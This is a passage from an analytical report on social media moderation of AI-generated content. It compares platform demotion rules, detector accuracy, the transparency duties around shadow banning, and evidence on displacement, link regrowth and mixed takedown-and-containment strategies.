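| YouTube | Low-quality AI content | Unclear | Unclear |
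| Deezer | A track that its detector identifies as AI-generated | A public tag on the album | No appeal announced |

On December 2, 2026, Meta announced that Facebook will stop recommending realistic AI posts whose creators have not labelled them, and will restrict the entire profile or Page of anyone who repeatedly fails to do so, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Facebook expands AI disclosures*. Instagram applies the same rule to posts. The rule now covers photorealistic images, whereas an older Meta help page gave a picture of a person riding a bull as an example of something that needed no label. Cartoons and minor edits remain exempt, and labelling a post does not in itself reduce its reach, according to Lacsina in *Posting AI images on Facebook or Instagram?*. Instagram will also warn users before they publish a file that contains technical signs of AI generation.

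Instagram had already introduced a similar rule for profiles in August. Net Influencer reports that Instagram may stop recommending a profile featuring an AI-generated person if it lacks an "AI-generated profile" label. Instagram notifies the owner, who can check the profile's standing on an Account Status page and regain eligibility by adding the label. TechRepublic's *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real* explains that people who only use AI as part of their creative work don't need the label.

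Snap adopted a stricter rule that excludes wholly AI-generated videos from recommendations even when they are labelled. It announced the rule for Spotlight, its short-video feed, on July 31, 2026, in *Rewarding Authentic Creativity on Spotlight*. Users can still post these videos, but only followers will come across them, according to The Next Web's *Snapchat will no longer recommend AI-generated videos on Spotlight*. Videos edited with Snapchat's own AI tools remain eligible and carry a marker. Snap did not explain how it would treat videos partly generated with other companies' tools.

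LinkedIn combines detection with user reports. Posts that it considers AI-generated and short on opinion stay mostly within the author's own network, according to The Decoder's *LinkedIn's war on AI slop is not just a policy update*. At the end of July, LinkedIn added a button for reporting posts that seem like AI slop. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button*, reports that the company had blocked billions of attempts to post automated comments in the preceding months. Users can report posts that a detector misses, but they can also report a post because they dislike its author.

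YouTube's approach depends more on quality than on whether AI was involved. According to eWeek's *YouTube CEO Says Cutting ‘AI Slop’ Is a 2026 Priority*, chief executive Neal Mohan wrote in a 2026 letter that YouTube would reduce the spread of low-quality AI content by building on its systems against spam and clickbait. Gupta (2026), in *Seven platforms just agreed on one rule*, writes that in July YouTube clarified which AI-assisted videos can still earn money. A creator whose recommendations fall can see the drop in the channel's traffic statistics, but can't tell from them whether YouTube demoted the videos or viewers lost interest.

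Deezer, a French music streaming service, has the longest record of excluding AI material. Since January 2025 it has used a detector to keep AI-generated tracks out of algorithmic recommendations and its editors' playlists, according to its *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). The detector looks for traces, usually inaudible to people, that music generators leave in the sound.

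### What demotion did to false and borderline content

The best-known figure for demotion comes from a 2017 email, obtained by BuzzFeed News, in which a Facebook manager wrote that the company could cut a story's future impressions by 80% after a fact-checker rated it false. The manager added that a rating typically took more than three days. If posts then gained engagement at the same pace as those in Edelson and colleagues' 2023 sample, less than a sixth of their engagement came after three days, so an 80% cut would have prevented at most about 13% of the total. Demotion would have helped more with stories that people kept reposting, because Facebook could also demote new posts that linked to a story already rated false.

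A technical failure provides another estimate of how much demotion reduces views. The Verge reported in 2022 that, from October 2021 until March 2022, Facebook's ranking software failed to demote some posts properly, including posts by people who had repeatedly shared misinformation. According to an internal report, views of such posts rose by as much as 30% worldwide. If the failure caused the whole rise, demotion had been reducing views by about 23%. The reduction would be larger if some demotions still worked during the failure. Meta said the problem had no meaningful long-term effect on its measurements.

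Outside researchers have also detected the effect of Facebook's penalties for repeat offenders. In *Measuring the effect of Facebook's downranking interventions against groups and websites that repeatedly share misinformation* (2022), Vincent, Théro and Shabayek found that engagement per post fell significantly after a group or website published two or more links that fact-checkers rated false. They had to infer from public engagement counts which groups and sites Facebook was penalizing.

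YouTube (2019) announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules without doing so. By the end of that year, the company said that Americans were spending 70% less time on average watching recommended borderline videos from channels they did not subscribe to. *A Longitudinal Analysis of YouTube's Promotion of Conspiracy Videos* (Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid, 2020) examined about 8 million recommendations over 15 months and found that recommendations of conspiracy videos fell sharply, then partly recovered to about 40% below their level when YouTube announced the change. The two figures measure different things, because YouTube counted watch time by real users, while the researchers collected recommendations without logging in and so missed the effect of each person's viewing history. Still, the partial recovery suggests that a single measurement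 soon after a change can overstate its lasting effect.

### The ranking changes around the 2020 election

After the US election in November 2020, Facebook temporarily gave more weight to a score for the quality of news publishers, one of several emergency measures meant to slow false claims about voter fraud. *The New York Times* reported that mainstream outlets such as CNN and NPR became more visible, while highly partisan pages such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats became less visible.

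These measures make one of the main experiments on feeds harder to interpret. During the same election, Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. These users saw more content from untrustworthy sources than users who kept the normal ranking. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi and colleagues showed that the share of misinformation in the normal feed had dropped during the emergency measures. The experiment therefore compared a chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of the normal one, so it doesn't show that Facebook's ranking generally protects people from misinformation.

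The drop is evidence that a platform can reduce misinformation across its whole feed within days, without deleting anything. It is unclear which measure caused the drop, because Facebook made several changes at once, and the end of the campaign could also have changed what people posted.

### What happened to the reach of AI content

LinkedIn has published the most direct result for AI content. Rogelberg (2026), in *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn’s ‘seems like AI slop’ button*, reports that by mid-August views of content the platform classed as AI slop had fallen 40% in a few weeks. If shares fell in the same proportion, any post that started with an R below about 1.7 would stop spreading. But LinkedIn both classifies the content and counts the views. Measured views would also fall if authors learned to evade the classifier, even if readers noticed no improvement. Pangram's measurements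 from users' browsers could test the claim, since they cover the months just before the change.

Fully AI-generated tracks made up more than half of new uploads to Deezer on peak days in June 2026 but only 1 to 3% of streams, a gap Deezer attributes to excluding them from recommendations. Some of the gap would exist anyway, because new tracks compete with decades of older music and most tracks by unknown musicians find few listeners. A fairer test would compare AI tracks with new human tracks by artists who have no following.

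Deezer says up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning someone used software or fake accounts to play them and collect royalties. If that share still holds, real listening to AI tracks is below half a percent of all streams. Excluding AI tracks from recommendations can't stop this fraud, because bots can play tracks that aren't recommended. Deezer withholds royalties for the fraudulent streams, and in July 2026 it said it would also delete AI tracks that were used for fraud or that nobody had played for six months. Deleting unplayed tracks cannot reduce how much AI music people hear.

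Facebook said that views of original Reels, its short videos, and the time people spent watching them roughly doubled in the second half of 2025, after it acted against spammy content (Tubefilter, 2026). Facebook did not single out AI content, and these figures don't measure whether views of spam fell.

### AI detection as the trigger

These limits apply only to content that a platform identifies as AI-made. Meta acknowledges that its systems can't identify all of it. Its rule therefore relies on creators to label their own work, so the penalty for hiding the use of AI has to be greater than the disadvantage of disclosing it.

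Suppose a creator gets 80% of a video's views from recommendations, and a label would put off a fifth of viewers. If the creator leaves the label off and Meta notices, the video loses that 80%. On average, labelling is the better choice once Meta catches more than a quarter of unlabelled videos. But a scammer with a fake video of a banker has no reason to label it at any rate of detection, because the label would ruin the scam, and losing 80% of the audience is still better than convincing nobody. The restriction on repeat offenders adds little if the scammer uses each account once. A disclosure rule should therefore get many ordinary creators to label their videos, but against deliberate deception it works only as well as the detector.

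Detectors also flag human work. PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes 'Made with AI' Label to 'AI Info' After Widespread Backlash* (2024) reports that in 2024 Instagram put its "Made with AI" tag on photographs that were 99% or more untouched by AI, because some Photoshop tools left a marker in the file. The label embarrassed photographers, and under the new rule the same kind of mistake could deprive a picture of most of its audience. Hutchinson's *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (2026) quotes Instagram's admission that its systems "may not always get this right". The creator can request a review, but delay limits its value, as it does for appeals against removal.

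How often detectors make mistakes varies by medium. Deezer says its detector misses about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. With 90,000 AI tracks a day and about as many human ones, that would mean about 180 AI tracks missed and at most 9 human tracks wrongly excluded per day, or about 3,300 wrongly excluded a year. LinkedIn says it correctly identified generic content 94% of the time in early tests. The Decoder points out that outsiders can't verify this and that nobody knows how often LinkedIn flags legitimate posts. If 94% is the share of generic posts that LinkedIn catches, it doesn't measure mistakes on human writing.

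Even a perfect detector of AI-generated posts would not show which posts are harmful. Suppose that 300 of every 1,000 posts are AI-made, that 2% of those are harmful, and that a platform excludes everything its detector flags. If the detector catches 94% of AI posts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, the platform excludes 289 posts, of which about 6 are harmful. This is acceptable for reducing slop, where the volume is itself the problem, but it is a poor way to fight fraud, because about 98% of the excluded posts are harmless and nearly all harmful posts written by people remain eligible for recommendation.

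Under Meta's rule, a labelled post keeps its reach even if it is misleading, unless it breaks another rule. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, lists AI-made faith healers and fake veterans among the material on Meta's platforms, and reports that Meta has repeatedly failed to remove realistic AI videos of child abuse. Labels would not fix any of these problems. In January 2025 Meta also announced that it would stop demoting posts that fact-checkers rated false in the United States, so creators there can lose recommendations for failing to disclose AI but no longer for a fact-checker's rating.

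Some harmful posts should stay up but reach fewer people. The Oversight Board considered one such case, an AI-generated post about the conflict between Israel and Iran. It found that the post risked misleading the public at a critical time but did not pose the risk of imminent physical harm that would justify removal. The Board said Meta should have given the post a "High Risk AI" label. Meta could also have demoted it to limit its audience, if the company had based that decision on the risk of misleading people instead of on the missing disclosure.

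### Hidden demotion and the duty to explain it

Demotion is harder for users to detect than removal, because they may notice only that fewer people respond to a post and may never learn why. Users call demotion without notice "shadow banning". Friedmann (2026), in *Great Disappearance Acts*, argues that the practice chills free expression and limits accountability. Users can't appeal a decision they don't know about, and a company could quietly demote its critics or competitors.

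In a 2022 survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, nearly one in ten American social media users believed that a platform had shadow banned them in the past year. Such beliefs are weak evidence of shadow banning, because posts also get little attention for ordinary reasons.

Audits of Twitter give firmer evidence. Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan (2021), in *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning*, checked more than 2.5 million profiles for visibility limits. Twitter had sometimes attributed such limits to bugs, but the researchers found this statistically unlikely because restricted accounts tended to interact with one another. Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes (2023), in *Silenced on social media*, repeatedly tested about 25,000 American accounts and found that shadow bans were rare overall but more common for accounts that behaved like bots. Twitter was also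 more likely to downrank replies from accounts that posted about politics, on both the left and the right. Neither group could see Twitter's reasons, so some of these restrictions may have been justified.

Platforms have one good argument for keeping demotions secret. Someone who posts a hundred variants and is notified about sixty learns which forty escaped detection. But notifying ordinary users can make demotion more effective. In 2023, X said that more than a third of authors deleted their post after learning that the company had restricted the post's reach.

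The EU's DSA requires platforms to give users a clear and specific statement of reasons when they restrict content because it is illegal or breaks the platform's terms, and it explicitly counts demotion as a restriction. The statement must identify the facts and the rule behind the decision, disclose any use of automation, and explain how to challenge it. All but the smallest platforms must also let users complain for at least six months, and may not decide complaints by software alone. Platforms do not have to give a statement of reasons for deceptive commercial content posted in high volume, so they need not give spammers information that could help them evade detection.

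In 2023 X made the account of Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, harder to find after he posted criticism of an EU proposal on child sexual abuse material. An Amsterdam court ruled in July 2024 that X had broken the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) by failing to explain the restriction properly. Mekić had to notice the restriction and go to court to get that ruling, which few users would do over a post that got little attention.

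The duty's scope is also unclear. Meta's December rule is easy to classify because the creator has broken a disclosure requirement and receives a notice. Snap, however, could argue that a fully AI-made video breaks no rule and that Spotlight simply prefers human work. The DSA separately requires platforms to explain the main criteria their recommendation systems use, but only in general terms in their terms of service, so a filmmaker would not learn from this explanation that Snap's detector had mistaken a particular video for AI.

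## Checking for side effects

When a platform deletes or limits harmful content, its figures usually improve, but the total harm may not fall. Suppose 1,000 people post harmful material, 150 of them ten times a day and the others once a day. If a ban drives the 150 to another site, the platform's count drops from 2,350 posts a day to 850, even if all 1,000 still post as much as before.

*The Great Ban* (Cima, Avvenuti and colleagues, 2024) followed 17,000 users after Reddit closed nearly 2,000 subreddits in 2020. About 15.6% of them left Reddit. Those who stayed became 6.6% less toxic on average, but 5% of users became more than 70% more toxic. Reddit's data can't show what the people who left did next.

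A platform therefore has to look for side effects that its usual figures miss.

| Side effect | What to count | Where | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Posts, active users and newcomers | The platform and the likeliest destinations, added together | From several months before to a year after |
| Regrowth of links | New links between the separated clusters | The platform and any other that its users link to | Until the number settles, and again after a major news event |
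| Lost useful exchange | Views of news and other harmless posts | Both sides of the cut | The same weeks one year apart |
| Distorted discussion | The mix of topics, weighted by views | The platform | Straight after, and again once people have adapted |

### Finding a fair comparison

Besides comparing the weeks before and after an intervention, a platform needs a comparison group to show what would have happened anyway, because platforms often act when something else is changing, such as during an election. The best comparisons are accounts or communities that break the same rules but that the platform has not acted on yet, since ordinary accounts differ from rule-breakers in too many ways.

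*Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to 165 bans of 101 influencers, comparing banned influencers with others whom platforms banned later. To include audiences that moved to other platforms, the study measured Google searches for each influencer and views of their Wikipedia page. If searches for the banned group fall by 60% while searches for the comparison group fall by 20%, the bans have halved searches, because 40% remain instead of 80%. After 12 months, bans had cut searches by 63% and page views by 43%. Temporary bans also reduced attention. Banning famous people therefore does more than move their audience elsewhere. But this measure only works for names that people look up, so it would miss an anonymous spam channel.

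A platform can run a better test than outside researchers because it decides when to act. If 40 groups of spam accounts qualify for removal, it can remove a random 20 now and the other 20 a month later, and compare the two sets in between. It should not delay removing intimate images or active frauds for a test. If people from the removed groups move into the remaining ones, the comparison will make removal look more effective than it was, so the platform should check that the two sets share few members.

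### Where banned communities go

*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known study of displacement. It followed r/The_Donald and r/Incels (a forum for men who blame women and society for their lack of relationships), two subreddits whose members set up their own websites. The researchers fitted straight lines to daily counts for the 120 days before and after each move. They left out the 15 days on either side because many members chose new usernames when they moved and would have looked like newcomers. The table gives the level of each fitted line on the day of the move.

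| Community | Daily count | On Reddit | On the new website | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/The_Donald | Newcomers | 215 | 137 | −36% |
| r/The_Donald | Active users | 7,593 | 2,819 | −63% |
| r/The_Donald | Posts | 26,650 | 12,234 | −54% |
| r/Incels | Newcomers | 225 | 10 | −96% |
| r/Incels | Active users | 960 | 183 | −81% |
| r/Incels | Posts | 4,840 | 2,189 | −55% |

The number of posts fell less than the number of users because the most active members were the most likely to move. The researchers found 8,651 usernames on both Reddit and the new r/The_Donald website, and these people typically posted less after the move.

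The users who moved to the new website also became more hostile. Among posts that mentioned the community's favourite targets, such as Democrats, the toxic share rose 42% from its earlier average. r/Incels showed no significant change. If posts fell by 54% while the toxic share rose by 42%, the number of toxic posts still fell by about a third. Nobody knows whether a smaller, angrier community does less harm offline. The study missed anyone who moved somewhere other than the official new website, so it probably overstates the decline.

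Displaced users can also change the site they move to. Many people from banned subreddits went to Voat, a much smaller site modelled on Reddit. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues, 2025) studied six of Voat's general-interest communities, on subjects such as gaming and technology, and found that toxicity doubled. Fewer than 5% of newcomers became central members in most months, so toxicity rose because of how many arrived, not because they took over leading positions. The matching communities on Reddit had 158 times as much activity, which explains how a small loss for Reddit could overwhelm Voat. The researchers could not tell which newcomers came from Reddit, so they counted everyone who arrived between one ban and the next.

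A check for side effects can reach opposite conclusions depending on what it counts. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (Ahmed, 2026) examines another platform, Voat, before and after Reddit banned r/FatPeopleHate, a forum for mocking fat people, in 2015. The matching Voat community had 180 posts and comments in the 90 days before the ban and 46,750 in the 90 days after. The share that discussed moving between platforms fell from 3.81% to 0.56%, but the estimated number rose from about 7 to about 260. Someone tracking only the share would conclude that migration was fading. Keyword searches for these discussions were also unreliable. Only a fifth of their matches were correct, and they missed 87% of the real cases. It is safer to count activity on the destination platform, and to start early, because activity in another Voat community in the study began to rise just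 before Reddit's ban.

Following individual users is more precise, but it covers fewer people. *The Big Ban Theory* (2026), a dataset of moderation actions, matches people who kept the same username on Reddit and Voat. For r/GreatAwakening, a forum for the QAnon conspiracy theory, it separately records what affected users later did on Reddit and on Voat. A platform needs both sets of records to estimate the total effect.

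### Displacement of AI-made sexual images

All of these bans took place before synthetic content became cheap to produce, and they broke up communities whose members knew one another. The evidence from AI-made sexual images is newer and more discouraging. MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for such images, closed on May 5, 2025, after a service provider cut it off. The US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act a week earlier.

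Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, tracked three other sites for the 23 weeks after the shutdown. For each, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of the site's other sexual categories that had closely followed the AI category in the past. The estimated effect is the gap that then opened between the two. Posts rose above the control on all three sites, by about 3,294 a week on a 4chan board where people request such images, 737 on a large forum and 103 on an image site.

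Displacement alone can hardly explain these increases. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts over roughly seven years, or about 130 a week, and the forum's increase alone was more than five times that. Better image generators may have appeared in the same months, which would have raised the AI categories but not the comparison categories. The forum's increase also began in mid-March, before the House vote. The study therefore gives good evidence that closing a major site did not reduce the total, but weaker evidence that the closure increased it. It ended in September 2025, before the FTC began enforcing the Act's 48-hour rule, so it doesn't test fast removal by platforms.

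Checks made after a takedown should also cover the tools used to make the content. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) cites an investigation that found about 5,000 deepfake models had moved to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, after another site, CivitAI, banned them. The checks should also include search engines, app stores and advertising platforms, which *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) identifies as routes to "nudify" apps.

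Takedown drives more people to other sites than containment does, because people who can still post have less reason to leave. When Reddit quarantined r/The_Donald in 2019, its moderators set up a backup website, but most members stayed until Reddit stopped them from posting in February 2020. Spammers, by contrast, need a large platform's audience, so after a ban they are more likely to open new accounts on the same platform, which is the first place to look for them.

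### Links that grow back

Deleting links gives people less reason to leave a platform, but they can post new links. *Adaptive link dynamics drive online hate networks and their mainstream influence* (Zheng, Sear and colleagues, 2023) tracked 1,848 hate communities that created 340,246 links to one another in two and a half years, or about 370 a day. If a link lasted 100 days on average before somebody deleted it or newer posts buried it, the communities would have about 37,000 working links at any time. If platforms deleted all of them in one day, new links would bring the number back to half its usual level after 69 days. To hold it at half, platforms would have to delete about 185 links every day.

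In the model by Zheng and colleagues, content can spread through the whole system if

(time a link lasts × time a community remembers the content) / (time to create a link × time to absorb the content)

is above 1. A single round of deletions changes none of these four times, so it only delays the spread. Removing each new link sooner, or making links slower to create, changes the ratio itself.

Links can also return much faster than usual around major news events. *U.S. Election Hardens Hate Universe* (2024) reports 592 connections involving Telegram among hate communities on November 1–3, 2020, and 2,366 on November 4–7, around the US presidential election. The daily rate roughly tripled. A platform that cut links in October and checked them only once, before the election, could have believed that the cuts had held.

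New links may also run through another platform. Johnson, Leahy and colleagues (2019) report in *Hidden resilience and adaptive dynamics of the global online hate ecology* that after Facebook banned the Ku Klux Klan, nearly 60 Klan groups remained on VKontakte, a Russian social network. When Ukraine blocked VKontakte, Klan supporters set up again on Facebook and wrote the Klan's name in Cyrillic letters, which made it harder for English-language software to detect.

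In a model from the same paper, removing links between two platforms speeds up spread on one of them. Suppose 100 communities on a loosely policed platform form a ring, and each passes content to the next. Some also link to a stricter platform, so content can take a shortcut by leaving the ring at one linked community and returning at another. If 40 communities have such links, content needs an average of 1.5 steps to reach one and another 1.5 after it returns. In the model, crossing the stricter platform is risky, and the risk grows with the number of links because they attract attention. If each link adds the equivalent of half a step, the 40 links add 20 steps, and the whole detour is equivalent to 23.

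| Links to the stricter platform | Steps along the ring | Cost of crossing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3 | 20 | 23 |
| 20 | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| 10 | 18 | 5 | 23 |
| 4 | 48 | 2 | 50 |

Removing half of the links shortens the detour, which becomes much longer only when nearly all of them are gone. This result depends on the assumption that fewer links make each crossing safer. A platform that has just deleted 20 links is probably watching the remaining ones more closely, so the detour may not get shorter in practice. Checking whether it does requires data from the other platform.

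### What rewiring means for one-off cuts

Whether changing links helps or harms depends on who changes them. *Epidemic dynamics on an adaptive network* (Gross) models healthy people who replace their links to infected people with links to other healthy ones, which makes it harder for a disease to persist. Users who unfollow accounts that post scams would be the equivalent on a platform. *Coevolutionary dynamics of information spreading and heterophilic link rewiring* (2023) models the opposite, where people who have a piece of information drop contacts who already know it and link to people who don't. Faster rewiring doesn't change the threshold for spreading, but above that threshold the information reaches more people. Scammers rewire in this way, because anyone who has already seen the scam is of little further use to them. Cutting links may therefore work on ordinary users but fail against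 people who are looking for an audience.

Careful targeting can still help when removed groups are replaced. *Adaptive Epidemic Dynamics on Hypergraphs with Group-Level Immunization and Rewiring* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) simulates a disease that spreads inside groups and tests what happens when groups are switched off or replaced with new ones. Targeting the groups with the most infection reduced the disease much more than choosing groups at random. But in the model, a group infects a member only if all its other members are infected, a far stricter condition than for online content, where watching one video can be enough.

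Cuts can be temporary. *Intermittent social distancing strategy for epidemic control* (Valdez, Macri and Braunstein, 2011) models people who break off contact with an infected person with some probability and restore it after a fixed time. Above a certain probability, the epidemic disappears. *Social distancing strategies against disease spreading* (2013) explains that a temporary break works as well as a permanent one if it lasts longer than the infection. On the public WhatsApp groups described earlier, 80% of images circulated for no more than two days, so blocking forwarding between groups for three days might be enough for many of them. A three-day block would only interrupt a hate movement, because it keeps producing new material.

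Regrowth of links weakens containment more than takedown, because people on both sides of a cut keep their accounts, whereas banned users must rebuild an audience as well as their links. The evidence on regrowth mostly describes human movements that made their links by hand. Software that manages many accounts could make links faster, so it would be sensible to count them daily after an intervention against AI spam.

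### What else the bridges carry

The links between clusters also carry news, offers of help and opposing arguments. If 2% of the posts that cross a link are harmful, closing it blocks 49 harmless posts for each harmful one.

The largest test of such a loss is Meta's 2023 block on news in Canada. The Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Old News, New Reality* (2024) compared four weeks in mid-2023 with the same weeks in 2024 and found that engagement with Canadian news outlets across five platforms fell 43%. The three platforms that Meta doesn't own offset little of the loss. People had not turned to other sources, and only 22% of Canadians knew about the block.

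Some users found ways around Meta's news ban in Canada. They added a character to a web address and told readers to remove it, or posted screenshots of articles. In Facebook groups about Canadian politics, the number of screenshots tripled within four months, and they drew as much engagement as news links had before the ban. The Fix's *Canadian publishers are still adapting two years after Meta's news ban* (2025) reports that such workarounds continued. But they mostly helped people who were already looking for news, while casual readers saw less of it. A platform that blocks links to harmful material can expect the same difference between casual users and people who seek the material out. Blocking is therefore useful against scams, whose victims rarely go looking for them, but does less to stop extremists from reaching committed followers.

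The Canadian comparison has no control group, and the Observatory had to estimate lost views from American data. Meta also blocked a whole category of content, whereas a platform that cuts bridges would choose particular links. *Where to cut to delay a pandemic with minimum disruption?* (2021) shows how choosing well can limit the damage, scoring each link by how much its removal would slow an epidemic and how much it would disrupt other traffic. In a small example, cutting 3 of 16 links left everyone connected but raised the time for the infection to reach 90% of the network from 381 steps to 992. A platform could score its bridges in the same way, using harmful shares in place of infections and ordinary shares in place of other traffic.

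A platform can measure separation between groups with the E–I index, which Tomašević and colleagues applied to Voat. The index is the number of interactions between groups minus the number within them, divided by the total, so −1 means that nobody interacts with the other group. If two clusters have 70 interactions within them and 30 between them, the index is −0.4. Cutting half of the interactions between them lowers it to about −0.65.

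Bans separate people too. *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (2023) studied users of Gettr, a right-wing alternative to Twitter. It compared those banned from Twitter with similar users who still had Twitter accounts. The banned users were more active on Gettr and more likely to stay, and they could no longer argue with their opponents on Twitter. Each banned person therefore loses more contact than someone on one side of a cut bridge. But cutting a bridge affects everybody who used it, most of whom did nothing wrong, so it usually prevents more useful exchange in total. The studies of Gettr and the Canadian block concern posts and news made mainly by people. Closing a bridge that now carries mostly AI spam would prevent less useful exchange.

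### Distorted discussion

Even if a platform never misapplied its rules, removal could still change what people talk about, because some subjects attract more abusive language than others. Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2024), in *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, developed a way to measure this change and tested it on 5 million American political tweets. A language model turned each tweet into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding, so that tweets with similar meanings got similar lists. The researchers then removed toxic tweets and calculated how far the overall distribution had moved, using a measure called the Bhattacharyya distance. For a single number per tweet, it is

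D = (m₁ − m₂)² / [4(s₁² + s₂²)] + ½ ln[(s₁² + s₂²) / (2s₁s₂)],

where m₁ and m₂ are the averages before and after removal and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations, which measure how widely the tweets are spread. The first term grows if the average opinion shifts, and the second if the range of opinions narrows or widens. If nothing changes, D is 0.

Removing tweets at random had no effect. Removing the 3% of tweets that scored above 0.8 on a common toxicity scale changed the distribution about as much as deleting 4 of the 67 identified topics, although that removed twice as many tweets. About 96% of the change came from a narrower range of content. The most affected topics included insults to politicians, racism, Trump and Black Lives Matter.

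Habibi and colleagues also tested whether this was only the loss of rude words. They had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o mini rewrite toxic tweets politely instead of deleting them. The average toxicity score fell from 0.71 to 0.26, and the distribution changed less than under deletion. They propose rewriting as an alternative to removal, except for threats and defamation, but acknowledge that it costs more and that people may resent having their words changed. Rewriting can also change the meaning. In one of their examples, a tweet accusing the prophet Muhammad of serious crimes became a statement that people had described him "in various ways".

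Rewriting would do little about most harmful synthetic content, since a politely worded investment scam is still a scam. The measure is more useful, but it doesn't show which content is valuable, so a platform has to look at the topics that shrank before it treats a change as a loss. The tweets predate mass synthetic content, so the existing mix was a reasonable baseline. If someone has posted 10,000 variants of one claim, the mix is already distorted, and removing them may bring it closer to normal. In that case, the platform should compare the result with a sample from before those posts appeared.

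Takedown distorts discussion more than containment does if both act on the same posts, because deleted posts lose their whole audience. The difference can be small, since cutting a post's views by 90% changes what people see almost as much as deleting it. Counting each post once would miss this, so the platform should weight posts by views. Limits on sharing can also change the mix of posts people see. Facebook users whose feeds contained no reshared posts, for example, saw less political news.

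## Comparing the strategies when content starts in many places at once

Most of the calculations so far start from one seed or a few. Someone with a video generator and fifty accounts can plant hundreds of variants in different clusters on the same morning. The better strategy then depends on how many seeds there are and whether the content keeps spreading once it enters a cluster. The 2024 containment model doesn't help here because it leaves out individual posts.

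### One hundred clusters

This illustrative model uses assumptions that keep the arithmetic simple. A platform has 100 clusters of equal size, and someone places K seeds in them at random. The content fills any cluster it enters and crosses every open bridge, so a single seed reaches everybody if the platform does nothing. The platform can cut all the bridges, delete seeds before they spread, or do both. Its detector has a 90% probability of catching each seed before a deadline that depends on R, according to the removal-time formula given earlier.

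If the platform cuts the bridges, a cluster escapes only if every seed lands somewhere else. Each seed misses a given cluster with probability 0.99, so all K seeds miss it with probability 0.99^K. If the platform leaves the bridges open and relies on the detector, everybody escapes if the detector catches every seed, which has probability 0.9^K, and otherwise nobody does. If the platform does both, a seed fills a given cluster only if it lands there (1 in 100) and gets past the detector (1 in 10), which has a probability of 1 in 1,000.

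| Strategy | Expected share of clusters reached | K = 10 | K = 100 | K = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut all bridges | 1 − 0.99^K | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.3% |
| Remove 90% of seeds early, bridges open | 1 − 0.9^K | 65% | about 100% | about 100% |
| Do both | 1 − 0.999^K | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39.4% |

Cutting the bridges works better than removal for 10 and 100 seeds, but at 500 seeds, or five per cluster, neither achieves anything alone. Combining them works much better because their effects multiply. With K seeds, n clusters and a detector that misses a fraction m of the seeds, the expected share of the network reached is 1 − (1 − m/n)^K. Splitting a platform into 100 clusters has the same average effect as using a detector that misses a hundred times fewer seeds. A platform that could catch 99% of seeds in time would do as well on average as one that cut every bridge, and it would leave users'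 contacts intact.

The strategies differ in risk, which the averages don't show. With 10 seeds and open bridges, removal has a 35% chance of stopping the content completely and a 65% chance of stopping nothing. If the bridges are cut instead, the content almost always reaches eight to ten clusters.

To reach half of the clusters on average, a spammer needs 7 seeds against removal alone, 69 against bridge cutting alone, and 693 against both. Generating 693 variants is easy, but it is harder to find accounts with an audience in that many places, which is one more reason to remove accounts as well as posts.

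Some of the assumptions make containment look more effective than it is likely to be. If the spammer puts one of 100 seeds in each cluster instead of scattering them at random, the seeds reach every cluster even with all the bridges cut. If one cluster holds half of all accounts and 99 small ones share the rest, 10 randomly placed seeds reach about 52% of accounts. A platform will also rarely manage to cut every bridge. If it leaves enough for a single seed to reach two clusters on average, as in the earlier example of partly cut links, 10 seeds reach about 17 clusters instead of 9.6.

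### Content that fades inside each cluster

Most content is far less contagious than this. In *Branching process descriptions of information cascades on Twitter*, Gleeson, Onaga and colleagues (2020) reconstructed retweet cascades from two sets of tweets, one about Ireland's 2015 referendum on same-sex marriage and one containing web links from October 2010. Each retweet led to an average of 0.46 further retweets in the first set and 0.90 in the second. The second set over-represents popular links, so its average is probably too high for ordinary links. Even when the average is below 1, a few items can have an R well above 1.

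As on the even network described earlier, one seed produces 1/(1 − R) posts on average if R is below 1. Adding up the separate cascades from K seeds gives a total of about K/(1 − R), so reach is proportional to the number of seeds. *An "Opinion Reproduction Number" for Infodemics in a Bounded-Confidence Content-Spreading Process* (2024) makes the same approximation, on the expectation that it holds for the first few rounds of sharing.

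Suppose that R is 0.6, that 2% of shares cross a bridge, and that there are 500 seeds. If the platform does nothing, the seeds produce 1,250 posts. Cutting every bridge lowers R to 0.588 and the total to 1,214. Removing 90% of the seeds before anyone shares them lowers the total to 125. Cutting bridges does little because the content would have died out before it reached most of them. It helps more when R is close to 1, but even at R = 0.9 it reduces the total by 15%, far less than removal does.

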